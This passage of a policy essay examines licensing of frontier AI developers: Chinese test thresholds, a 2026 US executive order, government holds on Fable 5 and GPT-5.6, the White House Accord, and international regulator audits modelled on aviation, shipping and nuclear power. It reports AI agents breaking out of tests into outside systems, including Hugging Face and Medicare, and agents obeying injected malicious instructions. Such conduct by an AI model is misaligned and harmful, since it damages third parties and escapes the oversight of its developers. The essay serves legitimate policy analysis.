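| Questions covering the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | at least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | at most 5% refused |

The third test stops a company from passing with a model that refuses to discuss anything political.

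These numbers suit the risks they were written for. One rude or politically unwelcome answer does limited damage, so a regulator can accept a failure rate of 10%. The same approach would not work for catastrophic risks. If a model gave real help with a biological weapon once in every 1,000 requests, a test with 1,000 such requests would miss the problem 37% of the time.

The Chinese test doesn't require any such requests. The 2024 standard told companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help to make biological and chemical weapons, but it set no pass rate for these risks. The Measures also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public, so an agent that escaped during a test would fall outside the system.

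Chinese policy has since begun to address these risks. A governance framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about weapons, but it is not binding. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks. Neither document gives filing offices a test for hacking or loss of control.

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai all run public chatbots under this system, and each scored below 0.9 out of 4.3 in the Future of Life Institute's safety grades. A company can therefore pass a mandatory test before release and still do badly on the risks the test leaves out.

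### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The order says that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as California Insider reported.

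Whether the order covers a model depends on a classified test of the model's hacking ability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The order also has no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

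### Has the government been preventing releases?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) claims that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI names no examples, but two cases are public, both from June 2026.

The first involved Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were already on the market. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive forbidding any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from accessing the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had to switch off both models for every customer to comply, and that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

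The concern turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic described the method as narrow. It essentially meant asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix the flaws. The company argued that applying this standard for recalls across the industry would halt every new model release.

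The government lifted the controls at the end of June. According to Fortune (2026), Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Fable 5 returned worldwide, but the government initially cleared Mythos 5 only for American organisations.

The second case began on 26 June, when OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI sent officials a list of customers and got feedback, but the criteria were unclear, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*. The public launch followed about two weeks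 later. The Commerce Department approved the launch after more tests by its AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*.

"Regularly" overstates the public evidence. The government had one developer's models withdrawn after release and delayed the release of another's, and in both cases most of the restrictions ended within three weeks. There may have been other cases, since neither companies nor officials have to disclose them. ARI is right that the criteria are unspecified.

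A White House official, however, told CNBC that the government doesn't provide approvals for AI releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The same report cites two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models. Both accounts could be technically true if officials only make requests. But the request to OpenAI came two weeks after the government had forced its main competitor to switch off its best models, and OpenAI could reasonably fear the same treatment if it refused.

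Critics have concluded that the review is voluntary only in name, both in the progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and in the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

### A secret rulebook

The White House finished its review framework by early August and has kept it secret. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) reports that unnamed sources told Axios the framework exempts open-source models and limits how a company's employees can use a new model during the 30 days. In September, Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions*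 whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Keeping the tests secret is reasonable, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, notes that export controls have long combined public thresholds with classified methods. A company selling encryption could look up the key length that triggered a review without learning how officials would examine the product. An AI developer currently can't look up what would trigger a review of its model.

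The testing centre is also weak. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report carried by América TeVé, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. The government dismissed one director within days of hiring him, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since. Officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this will politicise the findings, while others hope it will bring more money and attention.

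### The White House Accord

On 29 September, after the summer's break-ins, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes four commitments:

- internal controls that monitor models in training and in use, and stop them from hacking or getting into systems they shouldn't
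- an internal team that checks these controls and fixes problems
- an external auditor
- an independent committee of the board that oversees both

The Accord covers training as well as release, so it addresses the failures behind the break-ins more directly than the June order does. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Some auditors may therefore start work before their clients have set these standards.

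The Accord is one page long and has no legal force. It sets no penalty for missing a deadline and gives no official the power to stop a release. It says only that turning the promises into law may make sense "over time". Each company can choose and pay its own auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did. None of the four lowest-graded companies outside the United States has signed. The signatories also plan to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warns could raise antitrust concerns. A law requiring these meetings, with officials present, would better protect the companies from antitrust claims.

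### Why license AI developers at all?

Licensing is the regulator's only instrument that can keep an incompetent developer from starting. In the earlier example of ten developers, a licence test with a 70% chance of excluding each of the two careless ones would cut the yearly chance of a severe accident from 22% to about 10% on average.

A licence also puts the burden of proof on the company. If an applicant can't explain who reads its logs, the regulator can refuse it a licence.

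Support for some government power to block releases is fairly broad. When the government shut down Anthropic's models, the company repeated that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". ARI's president, Brad Carson, also criticised the order but defended the power to block a model in extraordinary situations, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*.

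### Nobody agrees on what a safe model is

A regulator can't fairly refuse a licence without a standard. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, supports licences but says that the science of evaluating AI is in its infancy, and that developers still discover new problems after release. Testing has improved since then, but informed parties can still disagree sharply about how serious a problem is. In the Fable 5 case, Amazon's researchers and Anthropic were apparently discussing the same bypass, and the government treated it as grounds for a recall while Anthropic thought it minor. Someone will probably find a way around any model's safeguards, so a licensing standard has to specify how much bypassing is tolerable, and for which abilities.

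China avoided the problem by testing only things it could count. A Western regulator under pressure to set a pass mark might do the same, and certify only that models refuse a list of obviously bad requests.

A partial solution is to license the developer first, as the FAA does with airlines. Examiners can already check how a company contains its models, secures its systems and handles warnings. A company that fails these checks isn't ready to run a frontier model, whatever the model can do. Licensing wouldn't settle whether a particular model is safe to release, because a well-run company could still release a dangerous one.

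Reviews will also reject some careful developers by mistake. If the test in the example wrongly rejected each careful developer 10% of the time, it would have a 57% chance of excluding at least one of the eight. Rejected applicants would need a quick way to fix the problem and try again.

### Delay and a shortage of examiners

If a developer replaces its best model every four months, a 30-day review takes up a quarter of the time before the next model. OpenAI complained that the hold on GPT-5.6 kept the best tools from companies and the people who defend computer networks. The delay therefore does some harm to safety too, especially if attackers can get a similar model elsewhere.

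The regulator's capacity could matter more than the official time limit. If twenty developers each submitted four models a year, and each review took five people 30 days, six or seven reviews would usually be running at once, requiring about 33 examiners. At $300,000 each in pay and overheads, the examiners would use up the American testing centre's entire budget, leaving nothing for computing time.

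De Mooy wants a maximum period for the government's review, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. This protects developers from officials who would rather not decide, but an understaffed regulator would let models through unexamined. A legislature that can't promise to fund enough staff should therefore require reviews for fewer models, such as those with a large increase in hacking ability.

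### Incumbents, favourites and secret lists

Licensing, like any rule that is expensive to follow, can protect large companies from competitors, especially if those companies help write the standards. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the big developers have read the White House's framework while open-source developers were largely left out. The list of organisations with early access may matter even more. According to De Mooy, it had about 100 members in August and no published way to join. A bank on the list could repair its systems with a tool that a smaller rival couldn't get.

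Hundreds of services have passed China's review, which is some evidence against the fear that only a few giant companies would survive a permission requirement. But testing a model's refusals costs far less than seriously examining a frontier developer, and most of those services carry little risk of catastrophe.

The exemption for open-source models would help small developers, but a review before release is most valuable for these models because nobody can recall them once they are released. A government that wants to spare small developers should exempt weak models instead.

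Officials could also use the power to reward friends and punish critics. Before the June directive, Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon over its refusal to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and had sued the government for illegal retaliation. No public proof shows that the dispute influenced the shutdown, but without published criteria, the government can't easily show that it didn't. Altman objected to the same kind of discretion when he said he didn't like "the government picking the customers" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*).

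The James Madison Institute thinks this danger is built into any review before release, because the government can keep a company from earning revenue. The government could begin by asking for sensible safeguards and later ask for changes to what models say about politics. The institute cites China, where the state can veto both the product and its answers.

This objection is serious against a broad licence but weaker against a narrow one that lists the dangers officials may consider, excludes opinions, and lets a judge overrule officials quickly. De Mooy would also require written reasons, an appeal to another authority, and yearly statistics on how many models the government reviewed and what happened to them.

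ARI's plan for emergency orders has similar limits. Only certain senior officials could issue one, and it would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence that severe harm was imminent or already happening. Under the 72-hour limit, the order against Anthropic would have ended on 15 June unless the government had defended it before a judge.

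### Harm before release

Requiring a licence to release a model would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test. The Chinese and American reviews both focus on when outsiders get access, so they do little about internal use or the theft of weights before then.

Smith's answer is to license three stages of development. The table adds how each licence might have affected the 2026 break-ins.

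| Stage | Who needs the licence | Main conditions | Would it have helped in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | owner of the data centre | secure buildings and equipment | probably not |
| Training | developer | protection against theft, regular testing of the model | yes, if the conditions included containment of test agents |
| Release | developer | evidence of safe behaviour, monitoring afterwards | no, because the break-ins happened during tests |

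The training licence is the most useful of the three for regulating developers of uneven competence, because it applies before a careless company has a dangerous model. It is also the most intrusive, and a regulator would have to decide when ordinary research becomes training that needs permission. A compute threshold is a workable test, since a developer knows roughly how much computation it plans to use.

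### What the US Constitution allows

Just Security argues that the president can't create a compulsory licence without authority from an existing statute, which the June order doesn't invoke, or a new law from Congress. Export controls gave the government a way to stop Anthropic, but they are meant to control foreign access and are poorly suited to deciding whether a model is safe for Americans. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* also favours legislation, partly because the next president could undo any order this one issues.

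Even Congress would have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not the weights. They rely partly on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about a mathematician who needed a licence to publish encryption software. The courts treated code that people read as speech, but the appeals court did not extend this to code that only machines read, which model weights more closely resemble. The case is not binding, and the question remains open.

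If courts treated releasing a model as speech, a licence requirement would be a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech in advance instead of punishing it later. Courts distrust prior restraints but sometimes accept them when officials must follow clear standards and decide quickly, and a judge can review their decisions. Mark and Scher think a licence requirement could meet this test. They are much less confident that classifying AI research would survive a court challenge, since the government could defend it only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

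A secret framework with no published criteria or right of appeal would do badly on the same test. Publishing the criteria and allowing appeals would therefore make a licence more likely to survive in court, as well as fairer to developers.

Mark and Scher expect administrative procedure to be a bigger obstacle than free speech. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer them, which can take longer than a generation of AI models lasts. Congress could put the basic duties in the statute and let the agency update technical tests through a faster process.

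### Licences in grades

Licensing can allow for outcomes between full release and no release. De Mooy suggests a fixed list: release, release with conditions, limited release, a short delay to gather evidence, or restriction under a named law. The US government has already improvised some of these, by limiting GPT-5.6 to selected partners and clearing Mythos 5 for American organisations first. Publishing the list in advance would let developers see what they had to do to get a less restrictive outcome.

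The same idea could apply to developers. A new company could get a provisional licence that let it train a frontier model but required government examiners to watch its first tests of agents. After a year without serious containment failures, it could run agent tests without examiners. An established developer that failed to notice a break-in for three months could lose that permission until it fixed its monitoring. Failures that a developer finds and reports itself should count for less, as they do in aviation.

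Outside assessment would make the grades more credible. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the government's standards for reviewing models. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. The Federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners, so that a hospital or a small security company could apply for early access on the same terms as a large bank.

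## Checking the national regulators: aviation, shipping, nuclear power and AI

National regulators differ as much as the companies they oversee. One country may have a good AI law and enough staff to enforce it, while another has a similar law but only three officials. A careless developer could settle where oversight is weak and still offer its model to the rest of the world.

Aviation, shipping and nuclear power have had this problem for decades, because aircraft, ships and radioactive fallout all cross borders. In aviation, international auditors grade each country's regulator. Ports inspect foreign ships themselves, whatever the ships' own governments have done. In nuclear power, countries mostly invite foreign experts to review them.

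### How aviation grades regulators

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, sets safety standards but leaves each country to enforce them. Since 1999 it has audited how well they do so. Its auditors examine the national authority, not the airlines. They work through a standard list of questions, 790 of them in the version used from 2022 to 2024, and look for evidence behind each answer. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives the formula for the score:

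score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

If 700 questions apply to a country that builds no aircraft and it answers 490 satisfactorily, it scores 70%. The questions cover eight areas.

| Audit area | Average score, 2014 | Average score, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | 67.3% | 78.8% |
| Organisation of the authority | 62.2% | 73.8% |
| Licensing and training of personnel | 69.6% | 74.5% |
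| Aircraft operations | 64.9% | 71.9% |
| Airworthiness | 74.5% | 82.5% |
| Accident investigation | 53.5% | 56.1% |
| Air navigation services | 56.9% | 66.4% |
| Airports | 60.1% | 66.4% |

The overall average rose from 62% to 69% over those ten years and was still 69% in 2025, according to ICAO.

ICAO also sorts the same questions by what a regulator has to do, from passing a law to dealing with the problems its inspectors find. Countries score much higher on the early steps, so an audit that checked only their laws would miss most of their weaknesses. The average score for aviation law was 78% in 2024. The average for resolving safety problems was 57%, only two points higher than in 2014. West and Central African countries scored almost as well as European ones on their laws (83% against 85%) but about half as well on resolving problems (36% against 70%). About 40% of states had no working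 procedure for escalating penalties against an airline that failed to fix a fault, and 45% could not reliably recruit and keep enough qualified staff.

Individual countries vary more than the regional averages. ICAO (2025) counts 86 states with a score of 75% or higher. According to Deneys, a South African law firm, South Africa got a preliminary score of 95% in April 2026, the eighth highest in the world. *Nigeria Records Improved Aviation Safety Performance* (Izuora, 2026) reports that Nigeria rose from 70% in 2023 to 91% in April 2026. At the end of 2024, ICAO had never audited six of its members, including Somalia and Yemen.

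Some of the scores are also old. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) lists only 20 audits and related activities for 2025, and seven postponements. ICAO is considering whether old results should expire. They probably should, because scores can change a great deal. When ICAO compared consecutive audits of the same country, 50 scores had risen, by an average of 21 points, and 39 had fallen, by an average of 15.

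### What follows a bad score

A country with a deficiency has to correct it and show ICAO the evidence. ICAO can check a new regulation from its headquarters, but it sends a team to confirm that inspections are happening. In 2025 its auditors recorded 2,862 deficiencies and closed 985. The most serious result is a "significant safety concern", meaning that a state is letting an airline or another operator keep operating below the minimum international standards. ICAO publishes these concerns, and anyone can compare countries' scores on ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* page.

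ICAO can't ground an aircraft or fine a government. Most of the pressure comes from countries that can refuse to let foreign airlines land. The United States started its own assessments of national aviation authorities after a foreign airliner crashed in New York in 1990, according to the FAA. It puts a country in Category 1 if its authority meets ICAO's standards and in Category 2 if it doesn't.

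Mexico fell to Category 2 in 2021. FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment* explains that Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add any. American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own names. The restrictions hurt well-run Mexican airlines too, which gave them a reason to press their government for a better regulator. Mexico regained its Category 1 rating in 2023. In April 2025, Bangladesh and a joint authority for six Eastern Caribbean states were in Category 2, according to FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025).

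The European Union can ban a single airline or all of a country's airlines. After a June 2026 update, its bans covered 154 airlines. FlyMag reports that 126 were from 16 states with inadequate oversight, 22 were from Russia, and six were banned individually. The EU has used both kinds of ban on Angola. It banned TAAG, the national airline, in 2007 and all other Angolan airlines in 2008, then let TAAG return with restrictions in 2009.

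Kyrgyzstan left the EU's list of banned airlines in June 2026 after 20 years. Its regulator had recently suspended the certificates of five airlines, leaving seven, as part of an effort to get the ban lifted, according to ch-aviation (2026). This is encouraging evidence that a ban can make a regulator act against its own operators, though slowly. The European Commission says that countries under scrutiny tend to improve their oversight to keep their airlines off the list. That is plausible, but the Commission runs the list and has an interest in saying so.

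### Do higher scores mean fewer accidents?

ICAO found that countries' audit scores correlated with their accident rates, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, using audits up to the end of 2010. But a richer country can usually afford more inspectors as well as newer aircraft, better airports and better training, so the correlation would exist even if the inspectors achieved nothing. ICAO also has a chart showing far fewer fatal accidents since 1999 than the old accident rate would have produced, but it credits other causes as well, including better technology.

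Fatal airline accidents are now too rare to show whether a particular country's regulator is doing its job. Airlines worldwide had 0.11 fatal accidents per million departures in 2025. At that rate, a country whose airlines make 50,000 flights a year would have one about every 180 years. Even if its airlines were ten times as dangerous, it would have one only about every 18 years. So there is no good alternative to auditing the regulator directly, and the same will be true of AI.

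A good regulator can also fail badly. The FAA, which grades other countries, overlooked the dangers of Boeing's MCAS software. After the second 737 MAX crash on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, the European Union on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. Other countries had relied heavily on the FAA's approval of the MAX, but they had kept the power to overrule it.

### Ports that inspect foreign ships

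A ship's main regulator is its flag state, the country where its owner has registered it. The owner can choose almost any flag, and some registries attract business with low fees and light supervision. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, broke up off the coast of Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, 14 European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum, an agreement to inspect ships of any foreign flag in their ports. It now covers most of Europe's coastal states and Canada.

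Since 2011 the Memorandum has used a points system to decide how often to inspect each ship. For example, it might score a 16-year-old bulk carrier whose flag state has a poor record and whose owner has a reasonably good one.

| Feature | Points | Example ship |
|---|---|---|
| Oil, gas or chemical tanker, bulk carrier or passenger ship | 2 | 2 |
| More than 12 years old | 1 | 1 |
| Flag on the black list | 1 or 2, depending on how bad its record is | 2 |
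| Poor record of the classification society, the private body that surveys the ship | 1 | 0 |
| Poor record of the company that manages the ship | 2 | 0 |
| Two or more detentions in three years | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 5 |

A ship with five or more points is high risk, and port inspectors examine it every five to six months. Ships with fewer points are normally standard risk, with inspections every 10 to 12 months. A ship is low risk, with inspections every two to three years, only if its flag, classification society and company all have good records and its own recent inspections went well. Inspectors can board any ship sooner for reasons such as a collision or a credible complaint.

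If the owner of the example ship moved it to a well-rated flag, the total would drop to three, and the ship would face about three routine inspections in three years instead of six or seven, even with no repairs. The system limits this tactic by keeping the ship's detentions and the company's record when the flag changes. An AI regulator should likewise keep a developer's record when it moves to another country or sets up a new subsidiary.

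The Memorandum has traditionally sorted flags into white, grey and black lists, based on three years of detentions. The method treats a detention rate of 7% as normal and allows for chance. With N inspections, the limits are:

black list: more than 0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93) detentions

white list: fewer than 0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93) detentions

For a flag with 100 inspections, the limits are 11.7 and 2.3 detentions, so 12 or more put it on the black list and two or fewer put it on the white list. A flag with 30 inspections and no detentions can't get onto the white list, because 30 clean inspections could easily be luck. An AI regulator could treat a new developer's clean record the same way.

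Inspectors can detain a ship until its crew or owner fixes a serious fault. In recent years they have done roughly 16,000 to 17,000 inspections a year and detained ships in about 4% of them. A ship sailing under a black-listed flag is banned from the region's ports after its third detention within three years. The first ban lasts at least three months, later bans last longer, and eventually a ban can be permanent.

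Inspections seem to improve ships by the time they are next inspected. In a 2008 article on Swedish inspections, Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff found that an inspection cut the number of deficiencies at the next one by more than half. Part of that fall may be chance, since a ship with an unusually bad result is likely to do better next time anyway. Unlike OSHA's programme, Sweden's did not use a lottery to choose what to inspect.

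It is harder to tell how many bad ships go elsewhere. A ship that leaves the region also drops out of the region's records, so the remaining ships look better even if nobody has repaired anything. Other regions have similar agreements, but these vary in strictness. Since 2022 hundreds of ageing tankers have carried Russian oil under obscure or false flags to avoid sanctions. Many pass close to European coasts without calling at the ports where inspectors could board them.

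### Nuclear reviews before Fukushima

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), another UN body, sends teams of foreign experts to review reactors and national regulators, but only if the government invites them. In 1989, after the Chernobyl disaster, reactor operators founded a separate body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), to do worldwide what INPO does in the United States. WANO's teams visit member plants and keep their reports confidential.

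In 2007 an IAEA team reviewed Japan's nuclear regulator. The team found a comprehensive legal framework but recommended that Japan clarify how the regulator and a separate safety commission divided their work. The regulator also belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan had changed neither arrangement when the Fukushima accident happened in 2011.

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Its owner, Tepco, had prepared the plant for a wave of less than six metres. The plant lost power for its cooling pumps, and three reactors melted down. Tepco's own engineers had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible. The company commissioned further studies instead of building defences, and told the regulator about the figure only four days before the disaster.

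Foreign reviewers had several chances to help, but the review system made it unlikely that they would. WANO's reviews concentrated on how staff ran a plant, so they did not normally question whether its designers had planned for a large enough tsunami. The IAEA's review did cover the regulator and identified part of the problem, but Japan could ignore the advice without penalty. Countries can refuse to let a foreign aircraft land, but they had no similar power over a Japanese reactor. WANO later began visiting plants about every four years instead of six, and added emergency preparedness and aspects of plant design to its reviews.

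An AI review could have the same blind spot. Experts from a foreign institute might confirm that a regulator tests models carefully before release but never ask about the tests inside the developer's network, where the 2026 break-ins began.

### Certifying countries for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed combining an ICAO-style audit with consequences for failing it. Governments would set up an International AI Organization to agree on minimum standards and check whether each country's regulator enforced them. The organization would certify jurisdictions, while national authorities would oversee individual developers.

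Member states would then restrict trade with any jurisdiction that failed. They would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from that jurisdiction, and they could stop selling it specialised chips. A country might have to apply both restrictions to keep its own certificate, which would make it harder for one member to profit by trading with a country the others had restricted.

The proposal suits a field with many secrets because the international auditors would examine the regulator's staff, powers and inspection records, and would not need a developer's weights or training methods. Countries could also choose their own approach, whether licensing or regular audits, as long as it met the standard.

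But the import ban would be hard to enforce. A customs officer can see when an aircraft lands, but not whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part. Exporters would have to document which models their suppliers used, and many wouldn't know. A ban on AI services themselves would be easier to enforce, though narrower.

The countries with the most dangerous AI developers are also the hardest to punish for poor oversight. The United States and the EU can shut out Kyrgyz airlines with almost no harm to themselves. If American oversight of AI failed an audit, few governments would cut their companies off from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Russia is a partial exception in aviation. The EU added many Russian airlines to its safety list, but it had already closed its airspace to Russian airlines over the invasion of Ukraine.

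An audit today would find serious gaps in all the main jurisdictions, including the lack of a federal law in the United States and the shortage of examiners in the EU. If the standard were strict enough to be useful, none of them would pass at first, so a certification body would need provisional grades and deadlines for improvement.

### An IAEA for AI

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed an International AI Agency that would harmonise national rules, monitor whether countries follow them and share the benefits of AI. The agency could grow out of existing cooperation between governments' AI safety institutes, and later inspect data centres. Under a second agreement, countries could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI.

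Belfield relies on chips because they are easier to control than software. Several steps in making them depend on only one to three companies worldwide, whereas the sensitive nuclear goods that governments control have between six and 59 manufacturers each. Belfield's plan would give every advanced chip an identity number in a registry, and auditors would check at random that chips were where their owners claimed. Belfield also describes a scheme in which an auditor sends a coded challenge to a random chip. A slow answer suggests that the chip may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work.

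The name "IAEA for AI" can mislead, because the IAEA has two different jobs. Its best-known inspectors account for nuclear material, to check that governments don't divert it to weapons. Most countries have a legal duty to accept those inspections. The agency's reviews of reactor safety, including the one in Japan, are voluntary and carry no penalties. Counting chips resembles the first job, and could reveal a secret training run but not that a known developer was testing agents connected to the internet.

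Chip controls also act slowly. Suppose a country loses its certificate but already has 100,000 advanced chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they could reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American laws, in about 29 days. Belfield assumes that frontier training will need ever larger concentrations of chips, and accepts that the case weakens if training becomes much more efficient or developers can spread it over many sites. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compares nine policy areas and finds strong benefits from international cooperation on evaluating models, monitoring incidents and overseeing companies that rent out computing power, but lower or mixed benefits from cooperation on chip distribution.

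China would have reason to distrust any system that made its chip supply depend on a certificate from a body led by the United States and its allies. Hatz describes a nuclear precedent. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as a way to preserve the American lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came more than 20 years later. By then each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. One researcher in Hatz's review doubts a similar bargain on AI is likely until the major powers agree on what a stable situation would look like.

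### What AI authorities do together now

The closest thing to an international body is a network of government AI institutes, launched in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China. In December 2025 it renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It helps members learn to test models but has no authority over members or developers.

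Members have run several joint tests. In the third, in 2025, institutes gave AI agents the same tasks in different languages and looked for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and weaknesses in cybersecurity. They mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests, because small differences in the set-up can change the result. The American and British institutes also tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release in 2024 (*International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025).

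This work is useful because before a country can accept another's tests, both have to know that the same model would get roughly the same result in each. A small country could then rely on the British or Japanese institute for testing and spend its own money on enforcement. In aviation, regional bodies do some of the inspecting for several small countries, though ICAO still holds each government responsible. But the joint tests cover only models, and nobody audits the institutes or the regulators that would have to act on the results.

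The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. If an agent from an American company broke into a Chinese power grid during a test, the American government could use the channel to explain that it was an accident before China treated it as an attack. But the American government would first have to know about the break-in, and in 2026 developers took up to several months to discover break-ins by their own agents. The channel also doesn't let either country check how the other supervises its developers.

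A simpler measure, a shared list of duty officers reachable day and night in each country, would have helped Australia, because OpenAI reported the Medicare break-in to a low-level public inbox. The list would cost very little. Members could also agree to pass on any report involving a victim in another country.

### What could take the place of a port?

Countries can use ports and landing rights to enforce safety standards because ships and aircraft have to arrive somewhere. AI models don't have to pass through any single place, but governments control several points that developers or their customers use.

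| Point of control | What a government could refuse | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to customers | permission to sell access to a model in its territory | agents and criminals don't need permission |
| Data centres and cloud companies | computing power to train or run a model | the developer can use computers in another country |
| Advanced chips | exports to a country with weak oversight | chips already delivered or smuggled |
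| Download platforms | hosting of a model's weights | copies on other sites and private computers |

Access to customers is the nearest equivalent of an airline's landing rights, at least for AI developers that need paying users abroad. A large market can make entry depend on how well a developer's home country supervises it. The EU already applies its rules to foreign developers, and it could examine those from countries with weak oversight more often, as ports do with ships that fly blacklisted flags.

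Open weights are, however, easier to inspect than ships, because every institute can download and test the same model without permission. The American testing centre tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 and found that agents built on them were far more likely than agents built on American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were given. A government may not be impartial when it tests a rival's products, so it would be better if several institutes repeated the tests, including some from countries without a leading developer. The network could publish the results as a record for each developer, much as the Paris Memorandum does for shipping companies.

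The institutes can't detain the model. They could ask download platforms to remove it and cloud companies not to run it, which would keep it away from most businesses but not from a determined criminal. An inspection after release therefore serves mainly to warn users and put a mark on the developer's record. Other countries depend on the developer's own government to examine the model before release.

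These controls would not have stopped the Medicare break-in either. Like the tankers that sail past Europe without stopping, OpenAI's agents never went anywhere a foreign inspector could have checked them first. Australia could threaten OpenAI's sales after the break-in, but beforehand it depended on the United States to oversee OpenAI, an American company.
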